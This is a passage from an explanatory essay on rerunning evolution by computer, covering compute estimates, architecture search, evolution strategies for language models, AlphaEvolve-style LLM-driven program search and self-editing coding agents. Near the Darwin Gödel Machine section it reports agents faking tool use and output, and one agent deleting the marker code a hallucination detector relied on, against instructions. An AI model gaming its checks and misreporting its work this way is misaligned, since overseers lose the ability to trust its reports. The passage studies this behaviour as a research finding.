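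The fact that AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is stronger evidence against the post than the result itself. In the discussion, Squark had named proving mathematical theorems as a creative task at which existing AI failed, and had argued that nobody could invent the necessary rules of thumb without copying them from the brain. The systems that produced the refutation do this kind of creative work, and their engineers built them without extracting any module from a brain. A defender of the post could reply that these systems learned from human writing, which contains much of what human brains have worked out, but this kind of copying is far easier than the kind Squark thought necessary.

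## Repeating evolution on computers: the cost and the attempts, 2012-2025

If evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, engineers could in principle produce it too by running evolution again on a computer. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom tried to determine whether engineers could obtain enough computing power to do this.

Shulman and Bostrom began by leaving out whatever engineers can skip, such as the evolution of the chemistry that powers cells, which may account for much of the selection that ever took place. If the important steps all concern nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, the relevant population shrinks from about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and other simple cells to about 10¹⁹ insects. They also counted neurons, because testing the candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary program, and a test of intelligence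 probably has to simulate a brain while it develops and learns.

If every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, the world contains about 10²⁴ insect neurons. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10²⁵. To repeat a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to simulate all these neurons a billion times faster than real time. The computing power required then depends on how detailed the model of each neuron is.

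| Model | Operations per second for each neuron | Operations per second to repeat evolution in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The top agrees with the table, but the bottom is a thousand times lower than their own figures imply, and they don't explain the difference. The fastest computer of the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so a century of progress at that rate would add 15 powers of ten and barely reach the bottom of the range.

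Nearly all of this computation would go into simulating animals other than humans. Before agriculture, humans had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons, less than one in ten million of the world's total. Most of the other animals were not our ancestors, but an engineer who reruns evolution without knowing which lineage will succeed has to simulate them too.

### What an engineer could leave out

Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid much of this work. Natural selection favours intelligence only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and a better brain may use more energy or take longer to mature. Where animals die young, learning has little time to be useful. Much selection also acts on unrelated traits, as when immune systems and parasites keep evolving in response to each other. Lethal mutations keep recurring, and evolution makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations.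 Populations get stuck on low fitness peaks, while an engineer could notice this and make the search explore more widely, or provide a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests. An engineer might also be able to judge a candidate without simulating its whole life.

They could not estimate the total saving, which for all they knew could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" (17 to 83 bits). The smallest of these savings would reduce the 10³⁷ operations per second for very simple neurons to 10³², which is still hopeless, and the largest would reduce it to 10¹², which a single graphics card can exceed. The estimate therefore shows that a faithful rerun is out of reach, but is almost no help in judging whether an efficient one is.

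### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used a similar calculation in a report forecasting when AI would transform the world. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* explains that the report used six biological comparisons to estimate the computation needed. One, the *evolution anchor*, is all the computation that animals performed from the first neurons to modern humans. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. That gives 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10⁴¹ operations over 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years).

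AI companies rarely publish how much computation their largest training runs use, but outside estimates for 2025 were a few times 10²⁶ operations. Even if the largest runs of 2026 reached 10²⁸, they would fall short of Cotra's figure by a factor of 10¹³.

Cotra regarded 10⁴¹ as an upper bound and expected the real requirement to be many orders of magnitude lower. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that the figure covers only the animals' neurons and leaves out their environment, which a computer would also have to simulate. He did not know how large the error was but thought it might be many orders of magnitude. One reader replied that the AI might instead play fairly simple games for an enormously long time.

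Cotra allows each animal 10⁴ operations per second. If simulating the environment needed the same amount per animal, the total would only double, but if it needed 10¹⁰ operations per second per animal, the total would rise about a millionfold, to 10⁴⁷ operations. Nobody knows how rich an environment has to be before general intelligence is worth having in it.

*Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* raises a more basic problem, which is that nobody knows how to specify a search space that contains a general intelligence and that engineers could search efficiently. Evolution had such a space in DNA and the chemistry of development. Without an equivalent, a search of 10⁴¹ operations could fail because its space contains no general intelligence. The bound also assumes that evolution on Earth was not exceptionally lucky, which we cannot infer from the fact that humans exist.

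Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth of *effective compute*, a measure that combines spending, hardware prices and better algorithms. Effective compute would grow by a factor of 10¹³ in 27 years if it tripled every year, or in 13 years if it grew tenfold every year. But better algorithms for training today's AI systems would not necessarily reduce the computation needed to simulate evolution.

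### When random search does nearly as well

Experiments on smaller problems can measure how much better evolution does than random search. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of searching for neural networks that recognise objects in pictures: evolution, random search and *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns to repeat choices that earned high scores. Each run tested 20,000 networks and took 450 graphics processors about a week. The researchers ran each method five times.

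Evolution and reinforcement learning reached similar final accuracy, and both beat random search. Evolution improved fastest early on. An enlarged version of evolution's best design set a record of 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand kinds of objects, and was the first evolved image classifier to surpass human designs.

People had fixed most of each network in advance. The search designed only two small modules, which were then stacked many times following a set plan. Each module had five steps, and each step applied two operations from a list of eight to earlier results and added the outputs. This allows about 3 × 10²⁹ descriptions, but all of them describe plausible image networks because experts were already using the eight operations.

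In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested how much the search method mattered in such spaces. One of their tasks was to design a network that predicts the next word in a text. The score is *perplexity*, roughly the number of words the network is choosing between, so lower is better. They compared random search with two leading methods, ENAS and DARTS. ENAS uses reinforcement learning, while DARTS gradually adjusts the design in the direction that improves the score.

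| Search method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Random search in an earlier study, 8 designs tested | 59.4 |
| Random search, over 300 designs tested | 56.4 |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 |
| Random search with weights shared between designs | 55.5 |

Earlier studies had made random search look poor by giving it very few tries. The best result in the table is partly luck, since a second run with different random numbers did worse, scoring 56.5. A network designed by hand scored 54.4, though it had an extra component that the searches did not use. On small pictures, random search had an error rate of 2.85% and ENAS 2.89%.

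A random search that tests 300 designs will usually miss anything much rarer than one in 300. If it does nearly as well as the leading methods, about one design in 300 must be that good, and finding one takes only about eight bits of information. The people who built the search space had already supplied the rest of the bias by excluding nearly all the networks that would have failed.

### Searching with less help

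*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed much of this help. Its candidates were complete learning programs with three parts, which set up the memory, made predictions and learned from examples. The programs could use 65 basic operations, nearly all from school mathematics, such as adding numbers or multiplying a list of numbers by a constant. None of these operations was a machine-learning technique or used calculus.

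They began with the simple task of finding a program that learns a straight-line relationship better than a standard method does. Random search found one such program in every 10 million. Evolution found them five times as often, so it had only 2.3 bits of bias on a 23-bit problem. This figure somewhat understates evolution's advantage, because they counted at most one success per run of 10,000 programs.

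Evolution's lead over random search grew as good programs became rarer. When the data came from a small neural network, random search found nothing, while evolution rediscovered the network and *backpropagation*, the standard method for working out how to change each of a network's weights. But evolution produced a learning method only when each program had to handle many tasks with different answers. With a single task, the programs stored the right weights, as one would expect from Baum's argument about short programs.

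The researchers had made these tests easier by allowing only the operations that a known solution needs and by fixing the length of each part. In a freer experiment, they started from empty programs and allowed up to 58 operations in a part. Each run used 10,000 processors for about five days, enough to test roughly 10 to 40 trillion programs at the reported speeds. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a hand-designed network with two layers. The best program told two kinds of object apart in small pictures with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network.

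The winning program contained several techniques that researchers already knew, such as averaging the weights over the course of training. Evolution found them without anyone listing them as options, which the earlier searches could not have done. But the program was still a very small learner, and the language it was written in could not express some techniques that modern image networks depend on.

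The design of the search also mattered. In a smaller version of the experiment, a basic evolutionary search never beat the hand-designed network in 30 runs. The researchers then let separate populations exchange programs, skipped programs that behaved identically to earlier ones, added a second set of pictures and stopped testing weak candidates early. With all four changes, 53% of runs succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to remove inefficiencies of this kind, but *AutoML-Zero* does not show how much similar changes would help in evolving a general intelligence.

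### Who writes the learning algorithm?

Clune had already proposed a much larger search of this kind in *AI-GAs*. An *AI-generating algorithm* would start from simple conditions and produce general intelligence by itself. It would search for network structures and learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which the networks learn. Clune considered generating the environments the hardest part, and researchers had hardly begun work on it.

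Clune's main argument came from the history of machine learning. Researchers first tried to program computer vision by hand. They then designed the features to look for, such as edges, and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012, networks learned the whole task and did better. Clune expected that learning systems would likewise come to be learned rather than designed by hand. He also argued that Darwinian evolution is the only approach we know can work, because it already has. He thought an AI-generating algorithm was more likely than manual design to reach general intelligence first, but acknowledged that natural evolution had required "unfathomable amounts of computation" and that engineers would have to find a version that needed less.

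Steven Byrnes argued in 2021 that people would write the learning algorithm themselves and use automated search only to tune its settings. People had directly invented every well-known learning algorithm, he wrote, and he expected general intelligence to be no different. He thought an outer search over learning algorithms would be slow and could therefore contribute little information to the design.

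His example was a search that had produced new rules for reinforcement learning. He calculated that the part the search found contained at most 104 bits, while running it would probably take thousands of lines of human-written code. One of the searches rediscovered a famous learning method, but the researchers had deliberately chosen a search space that included it. Li and Talwalkar's results suggest the same, since the designers of their search spaces had also done most of the work before the search began.

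Readers objected that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had programmed that ability. Byrnes did not count this as the kind of learning he meant, because GPT-3 did not keep learning in any lasting way. If this ability does count, then training had already produced a learning algorithm that no person wrote, without testing millions of separate learners.

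### Gradient descent

That training method was *gradient descent*, and it produced today's general AI systems. Engineers choose the structure of a large network and a score to improve, such as how well the network predicts the next word. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score, and gradient descent changes all the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

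A mutated copy provides much less information, because testing it gives only a single score. Suppose a network has d weights, and an engineer tests N copies with random changes, then moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. If the changes are small enough that their effects simply add up, the angle θ between this step and the best direction is given approximately by

cos² θ = N / (N + d).

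With 30 copies and a billion weights, cos² θ is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so the step is almost at right angles to the best direction. The engineer would need about a billion copies for cos² θ to reach one half. Backpropagation gives the best direction for the same examples in one calculation. Turing's point about teaching with rewards and punishments alone applies here on a much larger scale.

More efficient learning explains part of the gap between the 10⁴¹ operations in Cotra's anchor and the roughly 10²⁶ in a large training run. Training on data that is largely human writing explains another part.

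Byrnes has therefore been right so far that people would write the main learning algorithm. Clune's historical trend has continued in what that algorithm learns, since nobody programs a language model's knowledge of grammar or chemistry.

### The return of evolution strategies

Evolution nevertheless returned in 2025 as a way to adjust finished language models. An *evolution strategy* adds random noise to all the weights of a model to make N slightly different copies, and scores each copy. It then updates the weights w by the rule

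w ← w + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Zᵢ is how far its score was above or below average, and α sets the size of the step. Unlike Dawkins's program, which breeds from a single winner, this rule combines information from every copy, including the bad ones.

Researchers had long thought evolutionary methods impractical for large models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) note that Such and colleagues got encouraging results in 2017 by evolving networks through mutation alone, but that the largest networks evolved this way had only about four million weights. Qiu and colleagues adjusted models with up to eight billion weights. They used only 30 copies, while earlier studies had used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks.

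The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses gradients. The evolution strategy usually needed less than a fifth as many training examples to match reinforcement learning.

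In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two of the smaller models and got a different result.

| Model and study | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights: Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights: Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights: Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
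| Llama, 1 billion weights: Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The studies differ most in their GRPO scores, which were about three to four times higher in the second. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in software, settings or scoring may be responsible. As with random search in the earlier studies of network design, which method appears better depends heavily on how well the researchers ran the alternative. On three other sets of mathematical problems, the two methods scored within about four points of each other, with GRPO usually ahead.

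The evolution strategy also damaged other abilities. As the Qwen model was trained on Countdown, its accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10% from its best level, while the model trained with GRPO stayed stable. The evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. The formula for the angle suggests why, since nearly all of each step is noise unrelated to the task. That noise may hardly affect the Countdown score but still disturb other abilities.

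It is also surprising that 30 copies were enough. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites an explanation by Liang and colleagues. Around a trained model, the score curves strongly in only a few directions, so in practice the search has far fewer dimensions than the model has weights.

### Training from scratch

Evolving a language model from the beginning takes much more computation. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made large populations practical by simplifying the noise. The weights in a network form large tables. Their method can use one random number for each row and one for each column, and multiply them to get the noise for each entry. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of one for each of its 16.8 million entries. They used this method to improve a model with 14 billion weights,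 raising its score on a difficult 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%.

Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 copies per step. It predicted text slightly better than a network of similar dimensions trained by gradient descent (an error of 3.40 bits per character against 3.58), but took about 180 times as many GPU hours. The two networks also had different structures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. The researchers think such training is mainly useful when data are scarce but computing power is plentiful, or when a system has parts that backpropagation cannot handle.

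They prove that, under certain conditions, their method's average step approaches the gradient descent step as the number of weights grows. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that the simplified noise makes the steps only about 0.1% more variable in a network 4,096 units wide. In very large networks, the random copies therefore mainly estimate what backpropagation calculates directly, and they need more computation to do it.

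### Random guessing near a trained model

Even random search can work when it starts from a trained model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 5,000 versions of a language model by randomly changing its weights, kept the 50 that scored best on a task and combined their answers by voting. No version built on another, so this was single-step selection. With the same amount of training computation, the method mostly matched or beat GRPO and evolution strategies on models with up to eight billion weights. Some of the improvement came from better formatting of answers instead of better reasoning, and using 50 versions takes 50 times as much computation per answer.

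Useful changes were more common around larger models, and rare around small models and untrained networks. Most of these changes were specialised, so one that improved a model's mathematics might make it worse at chemistry.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect with a small network that continues simple curves. They made 1,000 random changes to its weights and looked for versions that could continue a straight line. Without prior training, the changes barely affected its output. After training on several kinds of curve, the changes produced many different continuations, and some fitted the line well. After training on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, so random changes could hardly improve it.

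Random guessing therefore succeeded here for much the same reason as in Li and Talwalkar's experiments, because good candidates were common in the region searched. People had chosen the region by hand in those experiments, while here it was the area around a trained network, which gradient descent had already found.

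## Evolution with language models proposing the changes, 2022-2026

A language model trained on human code can also make good candidates common by writing them. Since 2022, researchers have used such models as the mutation operator in evolutionary searches for programs.

In each round, the search picks a parent program from an archive, usually favouring programs with high scores. The language model reads the parent, often along with its score and a few other good programs, and proposes an edit. A test runs the edited program and gives it a score. The new program then joins the archive and may become a parent in a later round. The University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents writes the first two steps as Vary(P) = Generate(Sample(P)), where P is the archive, Sample is a fixed rule for picking parents, and Generate is the model's edit.

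Only the Generate step is new. It does roughly what Lenat wanted plausible mutation to do, but the model learns which changes are plausible from code that programmers have written and revised.

### Fixing several mistakes at once

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared a language model's edits with random ones. The model had 300 million weights and had learned from changes that programmers saved on the code-sharing site GitHub. Given a file and a programmer's short note on the purpose of a change, it predicted the change.

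The test used a very short function that reports whether the number of 1s among four bits is odd. The researchers introduced up to five bugs, and a single edit had to fix them all. Each of the first four bugs gave a variable the wrong name, and the fifth made the function divide by three instead of two. Every bug replaced one element of the program with another. The random operator could make only this kind of change, which gave it the best chance of success.

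Random edits succeeded exponentially less often as the number of bugs grew, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The model could fix all five, and its success rate fell noticeably only with the fifth bug, which was of a different type.

Random edits had no successes in 100,000 attempts, so their true success rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. If the model succeeded in 1% of its attempts, it would have at least 8.4 bits of bias relative to random edits, and if it succeeded in half of them, at least 14 bits.

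How the gap grows with the number of bugs matters more than its size. Suppose a random edit has a 1 in 16 chance of fixing any one bug. Fixing five at once then takes about a million attempts, and each further bug adds four bits to the advantage of an operator that fixes many bugs as easily as one. Yudkowsky's five eye genes pose the same problem, because they are useful only together. An operator that can make all the necessary changes at once doesn't depend on selection favoring each one separately.

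The comparison favoured the model in one respect, because the random operator could not use the sentence in the file explaining what the function should do or the accompanying note, "Fixed bugs".

Lehman and colleagues' main experiment evolved programs that described two-dimensional robots made of joints and springs, a task absent from the model's training data. The robots had to walk in a simulation. The researchers started from simple handmade designs and asked the model for vague edits, such as a "small change" to the function that builds the robot. An archive kept the best robot for each combination of height, width and mass. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs, and the researchers trained the model further on successful edits, which made it a better mutation operator.

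What a model learned from these robots did not always apply to new ones. In one informal test, a model was trained on robots from some of the starting designs. Its predictions of how well robots from another starting design would walk had a correlation of only 0.08 with the actual results.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, applied the method to open problems in mathematics. Google DeepMind (2025) describes it as the first demonstration that functions written by a language model can help discover new and provably correct knowledge about such a problem. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find large sets of points with no three in a line, and better rules for packing items into bins. But it could evolve only one function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its model.

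In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) described FunSearch's successor, which evolves files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. If the problems were equally hard, needing a thousandth as many samples as FunSearch would amount to about ten more bits of bias. But AlphaEvolve can test each candidate for hours, while FunSearch needed tests that finished within 20 minutes. *AutoML-Zero*, which used random edits, tested trillions of programs to find a very small learner.

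The user provides a complete starting program, even a very crude one, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then builds a prompt from earlier programs, their scores and any background material from the user. Two versions of Google's Gemini model propose edits, a faster one that supplies many ideas and a stronger one that occasionally supplies better ones. Each edit specifies a passage of code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve runs new programs on easy tests first, so that it spends little computing time on weak ones. Its archive keeps programs of different kinds as well as those with the highest scores, because a search that keeps only the current best can stop improving.

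In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly evolved programs that search for an answer, rather than evolving the answer itself. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search that tries millions of possible answers, each with little compute. During a run, the winning programs tend to shift from those that make large improvements to those that make fine adjustments.

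Georgiev and colleagues also give a reason to search among programs when the answer is a mathematical object such as a network. Short programs can often produce elegant objects, and many different programs may produce the same object. Messy objects that are only slightly better than their neighbours may have no short program. Writing candidates as code therefore biases the search towards simplicity, much as the genotype-phenotype map does in biology. This helps if the best object is simple, but otherwise it usually works better to evolve a program that searches for the object.

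To find out which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered, Novikov and colleagues removed them one at a time. In the version without evolution, the model always received the original program instead of earlier improvements. Other versions left out the background information in the prompt, the prompts that the model writes for itself, the stronger model, or the ability to change more than one function. Every version did worse than the full system at finding ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). On a second problem, about packing spheres, the researchers tested only the versions without evolution and without background information, and both did worse. Each result is an average of three runs.

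### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, including matrices of complex numbers, with 48 multiplications of single numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Nobody had improved on Strassen's figure in 56 years for methods of this kind, which also work on larger matrices by treating blocks of numbers as single entries. The saving is small. For n × n matrices, the number of multiplications grows roughly as n^2.79 instead of n^2.81, and mathematicians already knew methods with smaller exponents.

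AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly. It started with a standard program that looks for multiplication methods by gradient descent and improved it through 15 mutations, and the improved program then found the method. In all, AlphaEvolve beat the best known results for 14 sizes of matrix.

On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size, up from the previous record of 592.

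Georgiev and colleagues later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and compared a strong language model with a cheap one. On one fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so the strong model had only about one more bit of bias. The strong model cost 15 to 30 times as much. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. A mixture of models sometimes did better than strong models alone, perhaps because the weaker model's proposals were more varied.

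Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. One evolved rule, a few lines long, helps decide which machine runs each new job. It recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise stand idle, for example because a machine had free processors but no memory left. Another rule made an important step in training Gemini 23% faster on average, which shortened the whole training by 1%. AlphaEvolve also made a piece of code for running a trained model 32% faster. It simplified a circuit in one of Google's chips, though other design tools found the same simplification independently.

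Other researchers have already surpassed some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical records. One problem is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.6340 to 2.63586, and ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, reached 2.63598. For an inequality from the analysis of waves, AlphaEvolve lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) lowered it to 0.3482 in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Another open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

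### An agent that edits its own code

AlphaEvolve edits programs that its users give it, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. Its name comes partly from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces these proofs with tests, because such proofs are almost never possible in practice.

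The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives it instructions and tools. This first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent studies records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

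Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming tasks: SWE-bench, which requires changes to existing software projects, and Polyglot, which consists of shorter exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the method with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
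| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the newest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the fourth row, the agent that makes the edits never changes, so the result shows how much the system achieves without self-improvement. This version still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 points on Polyglot. Removing the archive reduced the gains far more. Without an archive, the search cannot return to an earlier agent, so one bad edit handicaps every later one. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored worse than their parents, and so did some ancestors of the Avida organism that performed EQU.

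Self-modification improved the mutation operator. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. That is a gain of about two-thirds of a bit per edit, though this measures only whether the new agents work at all, not whether they are better.

The 38% on Polyglot was measured on only 50 tasks. On the full set, the best agent scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to select an agent whose score was raised by luck, which may explain part of the drop from 38% to 30.7%.

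Most of the improvements were practical, such as viewing and replacing parts of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. Some of these changes also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the SWE-bench score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the same model improved only from 35.6% to 36.8%, so the changes found there may have suited only one model.

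In a separate experiment, the system learned to game the measure it was scored on. The language model sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't, and even made up the tool's output. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored agents on how well they avoided this. The agent's code recorded markers whenever it used a tool, and the detector counted a false claim if those markers also appeared in the model's own text. After two modifications, one agent got a perfect score of 2 by removing the code that recorded the markers, although it had been told not to change them. The false claims continued, but the detector could no longer find them. Another agent scored 1.67 without gaming the measure.

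EURISKO had a similar problem when one of its heuristics got itself credited with other heuristics' discoveries. Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents during self-modification, because gaming was more frequent when the agents could see the code. But the agents could still change what the detector measured.

### Later self-editing agents

An agent's own score may be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) therefore judges an agent by the performance of all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this measure *clade-level metaproductivity* (a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants). According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the measure's true value could do everything a Gödel machine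 does. A real system can only estimate that value, because most possible descendants do not exist yet.

Another limitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine is that getting better at programming helps it modify itself only because self-modification is also programming. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. Each agent also follows a fixed, human-written procedure for deciding what to improve next.

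In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code the agent can edit. On Polyglot, their system improved about as much as the original. It also improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for training robots, where the original did poorly unless people adapted it to the task. Among other things, the agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. The researchers then moved agents from these two tasks to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. The agents remained good at producing better graders, and nearly all of this benefit came from the part that makes the modifications.

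This is the clearest evidence so far that such a system can learn something general about how to improve programs. But the language model and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. The researchers write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

Other designers have changed what happens within a single mutation. AlphaEvolve's model cannot test an edit before submitting it. In AVO, which the chip company NVIDIA introduced in March 2026, a coding agent chooses the parents and writes the edit, according to the University of Virginia's notes. The agent can read documentation, test several ideas, find out why one failed and try again before it submits a mutation.

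### Evolution compared with repeated sampling

If a language model can write good programs, asking it many times and keeping the best answer might work as well as evolution. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems by comparing ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods. Each method used language models from the same family and had a budget of $20 per problem. *Repeated sampling* asks for new programs each time without showing the model any earlier ones. *Sequential sampling* shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully. Both simple methods use scores only to choose the best program at the end.

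Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows three of the problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for comparison. Higher numbers are better.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
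| Sum of radii of 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Smallest triangle among a set of points | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |

The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have affected individual results. But they also tested three other areas, and at least one of the simple methods always matched or beat a purpose-built evolutionary system. In one area, the task was to design a sequence of language model calls that solves competition mathematics problems. When the researchers tested the designs more thoroughly, ShinkaEvolve's did no better than the one found by repeated sampling, and a simple majority vote among several answers beat both. The searches had scored each design on only a few noisy tests and picked designs that scored well by luck.

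These results seem to conflict with AlphaEvolve's tests, in which removing evolution hurt performance. The difficulty of the problems may explain the difference. If one proposal in a few hundred is good enough, repeated sampling will find it, as random search did in Li and Talwalkar's spaces of network designs. If the solution needs 15 improvements in a row, the model is unlikely to write them all at once, so building on earlier successes helps. The sphere problem appears to be the harder kind, since all three $20 searches ended far below AlphaEvolve's result. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so this comparison doesn't show how much evolution contributed.

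A language model can rewrite a whole function in one edit, and such an edit can cross much wider gaps between rewarded steps than a random change of one symbol. This can reduce the need for cumulative selection but does not remove it. As models improve, repeated sampling should be enough for more problems, and evolution should be useful mainly on problems still too hard to solve in one attempt.

### What people still supply

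Changing the problem often helped more than changing the search. For the inequality about waves, all the methods had reached the same bound of 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that it covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. All three methods they ran on the new version reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the original searches had made.

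Advice in the prompt also affects the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes hints from experts, such as placing circles at the corners and edges. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained almost no hints. A comparison between two systems can therefore be misleading if only one has such hints.

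The dependence on an automatic test is a more basic limit. Novikov and colleagues call it AlphaEvolve's main limitation, because many experiments in the natural sciences cannot run on a computer. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells customers to provide working code and measures of its quality. Georgiev and colleagues found that preparing a mathematical problem usually took at most a few hours, and that the system did best when the score rose smoothly towards a solution. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), by contrast, experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

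A score for general intelligence would be much harder to write than a score for packing circles. It would have to give partial credit for progress towards abilities nobody yet knows how to build, and resist gaming by programs that can rewrite themselves.

### Evolution, design or both

These systems are a form of evolutionary computation, but they differ from natural selection in how variants arise. A language model can change several dependent parts together, use advice about what might work, and often generates a reason for the change. In Novikov and colleagues' illustration, the model proposes enlarging an image classifier so it can learn more complex features. This is design on a small scale, but the reason may be wrong, and the program enters the archive only if it passes the tests.

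Most of the bias comes from the model. Choosing the best of 1,000 independent proposals supplies only about ten bits of information, and choosing the best of a million would supply only about 20. Random text would almost never form a program that runs, but the model's proposals usually make sense because it has learned from a vast amount of code that people wrote, tested and corrected. The user adds further bias through the starting program, the score and the choice of search space, as does cumulative selection when a solution needs many steps.

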